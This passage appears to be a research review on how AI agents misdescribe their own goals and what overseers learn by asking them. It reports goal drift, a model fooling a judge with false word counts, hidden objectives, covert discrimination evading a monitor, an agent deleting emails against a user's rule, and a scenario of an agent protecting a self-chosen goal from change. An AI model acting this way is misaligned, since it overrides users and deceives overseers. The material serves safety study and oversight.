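The student overestimates how much the news will change their behaviour. They then explain the disappointing result by deciding that parties are even more fun, which undoes part of the improvement. In a completely new situation, the student would start over, like a dieter who learns that one diet is too hard but always expects the next to work.

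Heidhues and colleagues find some support in data that Allcott and colleagues collected on payday loans. Inexperienced borrowers behaved as if their weight on the future were 0.73 but believed it was 0.92. For experienced borrowers, the actual and believed weights were both 0.86, which is closer to what inexperienced borrowers believed than to how they behaved. If experience taught people the truth about themselves, experienced borrowers should have believed their weight was near 0.73. They also overestimated how they would respond to a reward for borrowing less, as the model predicts. But nobody has tested directly for apparent sophistication.

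Heidhues and colleagues assume the stubborn self-image in their model and don't explain where it comes from. They acknowledge that real people revise such beliefs to some extent, but find that an agent in a stable environment may never have a reason to do so.

An AI assistant that kept a log of its actions but not its reasons could make the same mistake. If it were certain that it cared only about accuracy, it might explain its many changed answers by deciding that users who object are usually right. It would then give in more often, and would correctly predict how often. The error would become visible only if something changed, such as the assistant starting to work with users who were often wrong. Current models mostly can't yet predict themselves this well, and they predict even their ordinary behaviour badly.

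### When a stated goal competes with other drives

People on hunger strike act on a goal they have adopted, despite a powerful drive to eat. An AI agent might similarly act on what it believes it wants, even when its other tendencies conflict with it. A mistaken self-model would then suppress part of the agent's effective goal. Experiments on goal drift, an agent's departure from the goal in its instructions, give some idea of whether the self-model or the other tendencies would have more influence on behavior. Instructions are not a self-model, but they also state a goal in words that can conflict with what the agent learned in training.

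Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three coding agents series of twelve tasks and an instruction that favoured one value over another. One instruction, for example, was to write passwords directly into the code, which is convenient but insecure. In some runs, comments in the code favoured the opposite value. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were much more likely to break an instruction that went against security or privacy than one that supported them. When the instruction favoured efficiency over security and the comments disagreed, GPT-5 mini was breaking it in every run by the ninth task. Grok Code Fast 1 behaved differently, and comments could lead it to stop protecting privacy.

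In these conflicts, the agents often followed values from training over the stated goal, at least when something in the environment supported those values. If a self-model has no more influence than an instruction, many agents would keep their effective goals despite describing them wrongly. This fits Mahajan and colleagues' finding that many models followed their own stated ranking of values less well once it was in their instructions. However, all three coding agents date from 2025, and the tests covered only safety-related conflicts.

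Values can also be quite stable when nothing pushes against them. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), language models played characters with assigned values who talked to one another. By the stricter of two measures, 1.9% to 6.4% of the characters, depending on the model, moved away from the position they took in their first two conversations.

### Self-models that make themselves true

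*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* builds a theory of goals on the idea that believing something about oneself can help to make it true. It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the agent holds it. For example, "I will pick up the glass" is an action because believing it leads to picking up the glass. A goal is an outcome that the agent expects and that depends on its actions, such as having had enough to drink. On this theory, a data buyer that wrongly predicted it would care only about quality and price might come to care only about them. The theory has no full mathematical model yet, and it can't account for goals that seem unlikely at first, such as winning an Olympic medal.

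Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether descriptions of AI influence how a model behaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only what the training text contained about AI. The models then chose between a well-behaved and a harmful action in thousands of scenarios. In one, the model had to decide whether a successor should have the developers' values or the model's own.

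| Training text | Harmful choices in scenarios like those in the added documents | Harmful choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the text, but their effect persisted after all the models received the same further training in following instructions and behaving safely. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the ordinary one, so describing AI as badly behaved doesn't reliably make a model behave badly. The documents described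 AI systems in general, and the experiment didn't test whether they changed behaviour by changing how the models represented themselves.

A record of past behaviour might have a similar effect. If an agent infers its goals from what it has done, one lapse gives it a reason to lapse again. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) instructed models to maximise profit in a simulation of share trading, while a stream of messages urged them to favour firms with low emissions. The newer models kept to the goal almost perfectly for 30 rounds. But when they took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had drifted, many continued its drift, although they still had the original instructions. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the trading tests.

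In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 rounds before Menon and colleagues rewrote its instructions to favour low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually switched to the new goal.

The models may have treated the record as evidence of their own goals, but continuing a pattern would produce the same results. Some models named the right goal and still failed to pursue it. Unclear instructions also caused part of the drift. GPT-5-mini recovered fully once its instructions made clear that the goal also covered money in shares it already held.

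Models can also hold on to a self-description that contradicts itself. The forum post *incoherent ai identities can also be stable* reports an experiment in which five models received descriptions of what they were and rated how much they would like to switch to other descriptions. In 36 of 48 set-ups, averaged across the models, a contradictory description got the highest rating from models that already had it. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 accounted for most of this effect. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions but sometimes explained them away, once by arguing that they reflected real uncertainty about what it is. Coherent descriptions still got higher ratings overall. The experiment measured stated preferences, so it doesn't show that the models would have acted on the descriptions.

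### Discovering the error

An agent might instead find out that its self-model is wrong, and its goals could then change abruptly. Defenders of the discovery view describe how this might happen to a capable and well-behaved assistant:

1. To do long tasks well, the assistant learns to ask what each subgoal is for, because a subgoal that doesn't serve the larger goal wastes effort.
2. It then asks the same question about the user's request. It follows requests because training gave it that tendency, so the request may not be its ultimate goal either.
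3. No one has written its ultimate goal down. To find it, the assistant has to interpret its own tendencies, perhaps by imagining situations unlike anything in its training.
4. Several interpretations fit, and the assistant may settle on one that its developers never intended.
5. If it has a lasting memory, it can store this conclusion. It may also realise that a later change of mind would threaten its new goal, and start protecting it.

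Ordinary training might not prevent this. It penalises an assistant for abandoning its task, but the penalty applies less often as the behaviour becomes rarer. The assistant's resistance to abandoning its task may end up just strong enough for the situations that come up in training, and too weak for others.

Critics of the scenario distinguish thinking about a goal from changing it. People can ask why they get thirsty and wish they didn't, but they still get thirsty. Developers have used enormous amounts of computation to make models follow instructions, so that tendency may be just as hard to reason away. Defenders reply that an agent can adopt an explicit goal that overrides its drives, as hunger strikers do. But nearly all hunger strikers apparently still drink, so even a sincerely adopted goal may not override the strongest drives.

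The change might also happen without deliberate reasoning. During a long conversation, an agent could stumble on a new idea of what it wants and pursue it from then on. Or it might conclude that it has no ultimate goal and carry on as before.

A wrong self-model makes the scenario more dangerous, because an agent that described its goals correctly would have little to discover. The discovery could also come at a bad time. Like the student, an agent that predicts itself well in familiar conditions has no reason to look for an error until conditions change, which is when its overseers know least about how it will behave.

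There is little direct evidence either way. In 2024, researchers tested whether models of GPT-4's generation would step back from a subgoal to the goal it served, but not whether they would reinterpret their ultimate goals. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning shifts models' values predictably towards self-enhancement and conservation. Reasoning also made models 10% to 14% less responsive to economic, social and hierarchical context, though more sensitive to risk. Longer reasoning can therefore change which values a model expresses, but a predictable shift is very different from a sudden reinterpretation of its goals.

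### Passing a goal to a successor

The agent that buys data weighs five things but describes its goal as quality and price. If it briefs a helper with this description, it can correct the brief later. But if it builds a successor that adopts the description as its own goal, the successor will ignore the other three things. The successor could examine itself perfectly and find nothing missing, because it wants only quality and price.

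The loss needn't continue. At the same penalty for each weight, the successor would still mention price when describing its own goal, because leaving it out would do more harm than it saved. But suppose the successor builds a third agent at a time when every supplier charges the same. Price then makes no difference to any choice, so an efficient description leaves it out. Once prices differ again, the three agents achieve these gains over a coin toss, judged by the first agent's full goal:

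| Agent | What it wants | Gain with ordinary data | Gain with medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All five attributes | 0.337 | 0.473 |
| Second | Quality and price | 0.329 | 0.329 |
| Third | Quality | 0.282 | 0.282 |

When each agent builds its successor, it leaves out whatever makes no practical difference, and later agents have no reason to put it back. This happens only if agents build their successors from descriptions. An agent that copied its own parameters would pass on its effective goal without having to understand it.

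AI agents already write something like a description for a successor. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long task occasionally replaces the record of its work with a summary, which is called context compaction. In its coding tool Codex, OpenAI instructs the model to write this summary for "another LLM that will resume the task". *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the instructions. The model no longer sees whatever the summary omits, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, unless the agent can find it again in its files.

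In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, it never deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, when the user told it to continue, it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The compaction summary omitted the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 in which the rule survived (8%). Repeating the rule after compaction reduced the sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so the missing rule was only part of the problem.

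*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) draws a distinction that may explain this. An agent can lose an intention from its working text, or it can keep the intention there but fail to connect it to the thing it concerns. Repeating a rule would help with the first failure but not necessarily with the second.

An agent's main goal usually survives context compaction. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents spent hours building computer games, made around a thousand model calls and compacted their context several times. Between 96% and 100% of their work still served the task. When they went wrong, they departed from the plan or broke a rule about how to work.

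Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found the same pattern when agents had to recreate a program without cheating. On average, the summaries had lost about one of the three rules against cheating after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, summaries omitted instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Yet compacting more often barely affected the task scores of the two models that could read the most text and compacted often enough to test. An agent that judged its summaries by those scores would see little sign of a problem, like the data buyer that judged its brief by ordinary purchases.

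The lost rules came from users, however, and compaction does not change the model's parameters, so any goals the model acquired in training would survive. These experiments show how a description can lose part of a goal, but they do not show that an agent's own effective goal disappears.

### Do the errors compound?

Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that a perfectly rational agent can safely have the power to modify itself if it judges every change by its present goals. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if the agent is slightly imperfect. It might sometimes choose a suboptimal action, be slightly wrong about what humans value, have a slightly wrong model of the world, or discount the future at the wrong rate.

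Misalignment can compound only if the agent sometimes chooses suboptimal actions. In the worst case, the value it loses by step *t* is

ε ÷ γ^(t−1)

until it has lost everything, which is 1 ÷ (1 − γ). Here ε is the largest mistake the agent makes, measured by its effect on the total value it expects at that moment. The discount factor γ is how much it values a benefit one step from now compared with the same benefit today. An agent that chooses perfectly but is wrong about human values by up to ε can lose no more than about 2ε ÷ (1 − γ), however long it runs. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the worst cases are:

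| Step | Sometimes chooses suboptimal actions | Slightly wrong about human values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 21 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| 41 | 0.68 | 0.2 |
| 61 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| 67 | 10 (everything) | 0.2 |

The difference comes from discounting. At step 1, this agent values a benefit 66 steps away at about a thousandth of the same benefit today. It can therefore accept a change to itself that will ruin everything from step 67 onwards, because by its present standards this is only a tiny mistake. An agent that always chooses the action it judges best would reject the change, even if its knowledge were slightly wrong.

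These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent would do so badly. They also assume that the agent can change anything about itself at any time and that humans can't correct it.

The four imperfections do not include an agent's mistaken model of its own goal. The agent that is wrong about human values still follows its own goal consistently. To extend the results, someone would have to model an agent that acts on its effective goal but judges changes to itself by its self-model, and then prove how much value it could lose, as measured by its effective goal.

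The effect on goal stability probably depends on whether the error stays fixed. If the agent judged every change by the same slightly wrong self-model and made no other mistakes, its losses might stay limited, as they do for an agent that is wrong about human values. If each successor added a new error of up to ε when describing its own goal, the description could be off by as much as 50ε after 50 successors. The exponential result might even apply, because a change that looks best under a mistaken self-model can be a suboptimal action under the effective goal.

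### When a fixed self-description helps

A simple description of one's goals can also make those goals more stable. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that people's reluctance to abandon their goals is often useful. Someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne can ignore the ingredients for every other dish, and may be less tempted by a takeaway on the way home. Philosophers call this policy rational non-reconsideration. It is rational because it stops people from reopening a decision when their judgment is worse than when they made it.

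A simple goal can also guide action when the reasons behind it are too abstract to do so. People may take up football for the company and exercise, but during a match they try to win. "I want to win" is an incomplete account of why they play, but it is a far better guide to what to do next than the complete account would be.

An agent with this kind of commitment can still respond to changes in its goal's value. In one experiment that Holton and colleagues review, people working towards a goal paid less and less attention to news about the alternatives but still responded when their own goal lost value.

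Frequent self-examination can be less accurate than a fixed description that is slightly wrong. Suppose an agent re-estimates one of its weights every day, with a typical random error of 0.10. A second agent whose description is always off by 0.05 will usually be closer to the truth, and its choices will be more consistent from day to day.

A false self-image can occasionally cancel out another fault. Heidhues and colleagues describe a person who procrastinates without realizing it and concludes from their past record that they must usually be very busy. On an average day, they therefore think they have more free time than usual, so they get a reasonable amount done. Under other assumptions, the same false belief makes them take on too much work too early.

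The best practical evidence for fixed descriptions comes from context compaction. When Wang and colleagues kept users' rules in a separate list and attached it to each summary, over 90% of the rules survived, compared with an average of 17% in ordinary summaries. Developers could protect a description of an agent's goals in the same way. But a list also preserves mistakes, so an agent with a wrong description would pursue the wrong goal more steadily. Holton and colleagues note that people face the same danger when they keep pursuing a goal that no longer serves the values that led them to choose it.

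## What overseers can learn from asking an agent about its goals

An overseer, meaning anyone responsible for checking what an AI agent does, can ask the agent what it wants, but the answer may be wrong because the agent is lying or because it is mistaken about itself. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates these problems for ordinary facts. It defines a model as dishonest when its statement differs from its belief, and inaccurate when its belief differs from the truth. Across 27 models, all now old, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (correlation 0.87) but to lie more under pressure (correlation with honesty −0.60). Progress on one problem therefore need not bring progress on the other.

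### Sincere and mistaken

For questions about goals, the relevant belief is the agent's goal self-model, and the truth is its effective goal. The assistant that gives a good deal of weight to its users' approval might describe itself in any of these ways:

| | Accurate self-model | Mistaken self-model |
|---|---|---|
| **Sincere** | "I care about approval" (true) | "I care only about accuracy" (false) |
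| **Insincere** | "I care only about accuracy" (false) | "I care about approval" (true by luck) |

A perfect test for lying would catch an assistant that knowingly makes a false statement about its goals, but not one that believes the same statement. Honesty training has the same limit. It can make insincere agents sincere, but it doesn't correct their self-models. It could even replace a statement that was true by luck with a sincere false one.

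Suppose 100 agents have a hidden aim, and 60 of them know about it and lie when asked. Perfect honesty training would make those 60 admit it. The other 40 don't know they have the aim, so they would still deny it and would pass a perfect lie detector test.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* discusses a model trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decided whether to approve them. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically. It might have planned this, but according to the paper, it more likely acted by reflex, without any deeper awareness of why. If so, the model could sincerely deny that it discriminates.

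Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, think it is probably possible to train an honest model that has harmful goals but is not aware enough of them to report them. They also give a reason to keep working on lie detection. An AI that pursues a harmful goal through a long, careful plan may need to know what the goal is, so the most dangerous agents may be ones that know their goals and could lie about them.

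Current lie detectors are not reliable enough to establish what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hold a belief and deny it. One assumed that its user was a woman and chose feminine word forms when translating into French, but claimed to know nothing about the user's gender. Three detectors that did not read the model's reasoning had typical scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on models instructed to lie, but scored 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models. Guessing scores 0.5. A detector that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because the researchers had used that same reasoning to verify the models' beliefs.

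### Teaching models to admit what they know

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, found that a little training in admitting mistakes can make a model disclose much more. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the model answered a school-level question, correctly in half of them and wrongly in the other half. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model always replied honestly.

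The researchers next gave the model long tasks with a secret objective. In one, it had to book flights for a group of visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines, although other flights were far cheaper. Its instructions told it to keep the objective confidential. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether it had a hidden objective. They scored the answers as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

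Precision is the share of confessions that are true, and recall is the share of hidden objectives that the model confesses. The trained model scored 0.98 on average, and the original model, which never confessed, scored 0. When a task had no hidden objective, the trained model falsely confessed at most 1% of the time. Under further questioning, it revealed 28% to 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task. It carried out the hidden objectives as often as it had before the training.

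These models had their objectives written in their instructions, so they could confess without discovering anything about themselves. Their confessions also reflected what the instructions asked for, whether or not the models had managed to do it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the results might not carry over to goals acquired in training, which a model may pursue without being able to put them into words.

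Another of their experiments shows more directly what this kind of training teaches. They chose hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, so its beliefs differed from the truth. Most of the improvement in disclosing hidden objectives disappeared when they trained it to assess its answers according to the truth, but much of it returned when they trained it to assess them according to its own mistaken beliefs. The method seems to work by teaching a model to say what it believes, so an agent with a wrong model of its own goals would presumably learn to report that wrong model faithfully.

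OpenAI has tried rewarding honesty separately from the task. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that completes a task and then writes a confession, which is rewarded only for honesty. The model keeps its reward for the task even if it admits to cheating. In one experiment, it had to write sentences of specified lengths for a judge that was bad at counting. It learned to fool the judge by labelling each sentence with the required word count, whatever its real length. The same judge graded the confessions, but their accuracy rose to nearly 100%, probably because admitting a failure is easier than inventing a convincing lie.

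The confessions failed more often when the model had been confused than when it had misbehaved intentionally, as one would expect if training improves sincerity more than self-knowledge. Because the judge doesn't need to know the right answer, developers can use the method in all kinds of training. But such a judge might reward a sincere mistake that sounded plausible.

### Teaching models to describe what they learned

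Training a model to report behaviours that nobody has described to it is a harder task. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, attempted it in four steps:

1. They made hundreds of copies of one model, usually Llama-3.3-70B, and trained each on examples of a different behaviour. One copy, for instance, introduced new errors when asked to fix spelling.
2. They trained a single small add-on, called an adapter, across many of the copies at once. Whichever copy it was attached to, the adapter had to make that copy describe its own behaviour in answer to a general question, such as whether it had any unusual characteristics.
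3. They collected descriptions from copies they had set aside, and trained the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions to invented ones.
4. They attached the adapter to models unlike any it had trained on.

The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that other researchers had each trained to hide one of 14 worrying behaviours. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With the adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that examines a model's internals. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

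Larger models benefited more from the adapter. In the Qwen3 family, the share of correct descriptions with the adapter rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without it, the share stayed below 10% at every size. A much simpler adapter, which made a minimal change to one layer of the 14-billion-parameter model, achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues take this as a sign that the information was already in the model and the adapter only helped the model report it.

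The adapter was better at revealing behaviours than the goal behind them. One test model had learned 52 behaviours that all served the hidden aim of getting high scores from the reward models that grade answers during training. It disclosed 16 of these behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never disclosed the aim. An overseer would have learned a lot about the model's behaviour, but would have had to infer the goal from it.

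The adapter also did worse on behaviours that a model had before the adapter's training began. It described two such behaviours correctly in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the same behaviours afterwards. Goals that a model acquires in its original training may be especially hard to uncover with an adapter.

When Shenoy and colleagues attached the adapter to the original Llama model, many of the behaviours the model reported were made up from the adapter's training examples. They also tried the adapter on two models that other researchers had trained to underperform on tests. Of these models' answers, 33.0% mentioned deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% of answers from models that didn't underperform. Even the answers that correctly mentioned underperformance tended to get the details wrong. A typical one described failing questions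 about current events unless the user gave a password, which resembled the adapter's training examples rather than what these models did.

### False confessions

Some critics suspect that the adapter works partly by putting a model into the role of someone who confesses. They have found that pushing a model towards an unrelated character can bring out its hidden behaviours about as well as the adapter does. They have also found that writing the start of a model's answer can lead it to confess to things it doesn't do, but the original model is just as prone to this, so the adapter may not be the cause of these false confessions.

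Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of Llama-3.3-70B a set of 22 yes-or-no questions about its aims and training. It wrongly said that it had a hidden objective, a goal it was not meant to disclose, and a hidden goal related to how it was evaluated, and that it aimed to do whatever reward models rate highly. But it answered "no" when asked whether it had a secret objective.

They asked the same questions of a version of Llama that did have a hidden aim, which was to exploit the biases of reward models. It answered "yes" to only three of the eleven questions about this aim, while the ordinary model had answered "yes" to four. The model with the hidden aim also claimed that it secretly wanted to take over the world, which nobody had trained it to want. Each model therefore made four confessions, so an overseer who counted them could not have told which one had the hidden aim.

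Other models make false confessions less often than Llama. When Cooney and colleagues asked about four specific hidden behaviours, Llama falsely confessed to them 17.5% to 20% of the time, while two newer Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time. An overseer therefore needs to know how often a model confesses falsely before relying on its confessions. Most of the main experiments with introspection adapters used Llama-3.3-70B, so some of the invented reports may be due to that model's weaknesses.

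### What a confession is worth

When hidden aims are rare, even a small rate of false reports can make most reports false. Suppose that 50 of a hypothetical 1,000 agents have a hidden aim. If 90% of those 50 report it and 10% of the other 950 falsely report one, there would be 45 true reports and 95 false ones. Only 45 of the 140 reports, or about 32%, would be true.

The next table shows the results of changing one assumption. Agents unaware of their hidden aim are now assumed to say they have one as often as agents without a hidden aim do.

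| Assumption | Confessions that are true | Denials that are false |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 32% | 0.6% |
| Only 1% confess falsely | 83% | 0.5% |
| Half of the agents with a hidden aim are unaware of it | 21% | 2.8% |
| All of the agents with a hidden aim are unaware of it | 5% | 5% |

Reducing false confessions makes a confession much more informative. Mistaken self-models make both confessions and denials less informative, and in the last row the overseer learns nothing by asking. Honesty training can't help with that, because every agent in that row may already be sincere.

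The same reasoning applies to the adapter's reports of deliberate underperformance, which were about twice as common among models that did underperform. If 5% of models underperformed, one such report would raise the probability that a model had done so to only about 10%.

### Checking what an agent says

Untrained models describe themselves poorly, so an overseer should first compare an agent's self-report with the generic control, its answer to the same question about AI agents in general. When nobody can measure the behaviour directly, Blandfort and Pawar suggest using measurements from a similar model, or showing the model the exact situation and asking what a capable AI agent would do. Both methods predict behaviour at least as well as asking the model about itself, with less of the flattering bias.

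Measured behaviour is a better check than self-report, but the choice of judge matters. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked models about habits typical of AI assistants, such as refusing too readily or adding unwanted disclaimers. Their answers had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their behaviour. The models did better at describing how wordy they were (0.40). For responsiveness, self-reports agreed with AI judges (0.53) much more than with people (0.18). Agreement between an AI judge and a model's self-report is therefore weak confirmation, since both may be wrong in the same way.

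It also helps to ask about specific choices before general values. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models which of two situations was more likely to lead them to behave in a certain way, the answers correlated with behaviour at 0.22. The correlation was 0.04 when they asked for a rate, and 0.09 when they asked which of two conflicting values the models would follow. Part of the improvement probably came from models not having to state an incriminating number, since asking about AI agents in general also worked better than asking for a rate. The advantage disappeared when models could see the exact test questions.

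Answers to questions about choices are also easier to check. If an agent that buys data says it would pay more for a supplier that protects patients' privacy, the overseer can offer it that choice and see what it does. A general claim such as "I value privacy" is much harder to test. The overseer should present the choice in a separate conversation, because a question about values can influence what a model does next. Li and colleagues found that the order of questions within an interview also matters. It worked best to start with a multiple-choice question and move on to open ones, while opening with a broad question about the secret objective led to more denials.

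An overseer should repeat these checks when circumstances change, because an agent with a mistaken self-model may predict its own behaviour well only in stable conditions. For example, before the data buyer starts buying medical records, the overseer could ask it to predict its choices, then compare the predictions with what it does. The overseer should also repeat the checks after retraining, which can change an agent's behaviour without changing its description of itself.

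A model that reports accurately on one part of itself may not do so on another. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report their internal signals while altering some of those signals. This made the reports depend more on the signals they described, but not for neurons or layers that the training hadn't covered. Overseers with access to a model's internals can also check whether the same parts drive its choices and its reports, as Atkinson and colleagues did, though this can't yet confirm that an individual report is accurate.

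### When an agent reports nothing

An agent's denial that it has a goal is strong evidence only if the agent would probably have reported the goal if it had it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) gives an extreme example of uninformative denials. Researchers sometimes altered a model's internal computation and sometimes only pretended to, then asked the model whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5-7B answered "no" in all 94 scored trials with a real change and all 96 with a pretended one, so its answers carried no information. Its confidence in those answers was slightly informative, so an overseer may learn something from how sure a model is even when its answer never varies. Another, much smaller model gave a usable answer in only about one trial in seven.

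An overseer can estimate how far to trust an agent's denial that it has hidden aims by training copies of the agent to have known hidden aims and measuring how many report them. The test is most informative if the copies acquire their aims the way a real hidden aim might arise. If most copies report aims written into their instructions, like those in the work of Li and colleagues, that is only weak evidence that the agent would report an aim that emerged from months of training.

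An agent may also not mention a goal because nobody asked the right question. Barak and colleagues note that a model might honestly confess to everything it is asked about and still leave out problems its developers hadn't thought of. They see an advantage in reading a model's reasoning, which isn't limited to a fixed set of questions.

### Why it is still worth asking

Asking an agent about its goals takes little effort, and even an unreliable answer can help an overseer decide where to look. Suppose, for the same 1,000 agents, that a behavioural test takes much more effort, catches 80% of hidden aims and raises a false alarm for 5% of agents without one. Testing all 1,000 would catch 40 of the 50 hidden aims, with about 48 false alarms. If the two methods make unrelated errors, testing only the 140 agents that reported a hidden aim would catch 36, with about 5 false alarms. The overseer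 would run 860 fewer tests but miss four more hidden aims.

This works only if most agents with a hidden aim know about it. If half of them were unaware, only 25 of the 50 would confess, and the test would catch about 20. An overseer should therefore also test a random sample of the agents that deny having a hidden aim.

Self-reports may also improve faster than some other methods. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* argues that training models to describe themselves faithfully can scale up and generalise. An adapter takes a lot of work to build, but overseers can then quickly apply it to many versions of the same model. Confessions also work when a model does no written reasoning. In tests of how well a monitor could detect influences on a model's answers, Barak and colleagues found that confessions were often less useful than the model's reasoning but sometimes improved the results.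 They recommend using both.

A mistaken self-report can still be useful if it is sincere. Suppose the data buyer says it wants only quality and price, but its purchases of medical records show that it also cares about privacy. Overseers can predict what the buyer will do next more accurately from its purchases, but they can use the self-report to better predict what the helpers it briefs will neglect.
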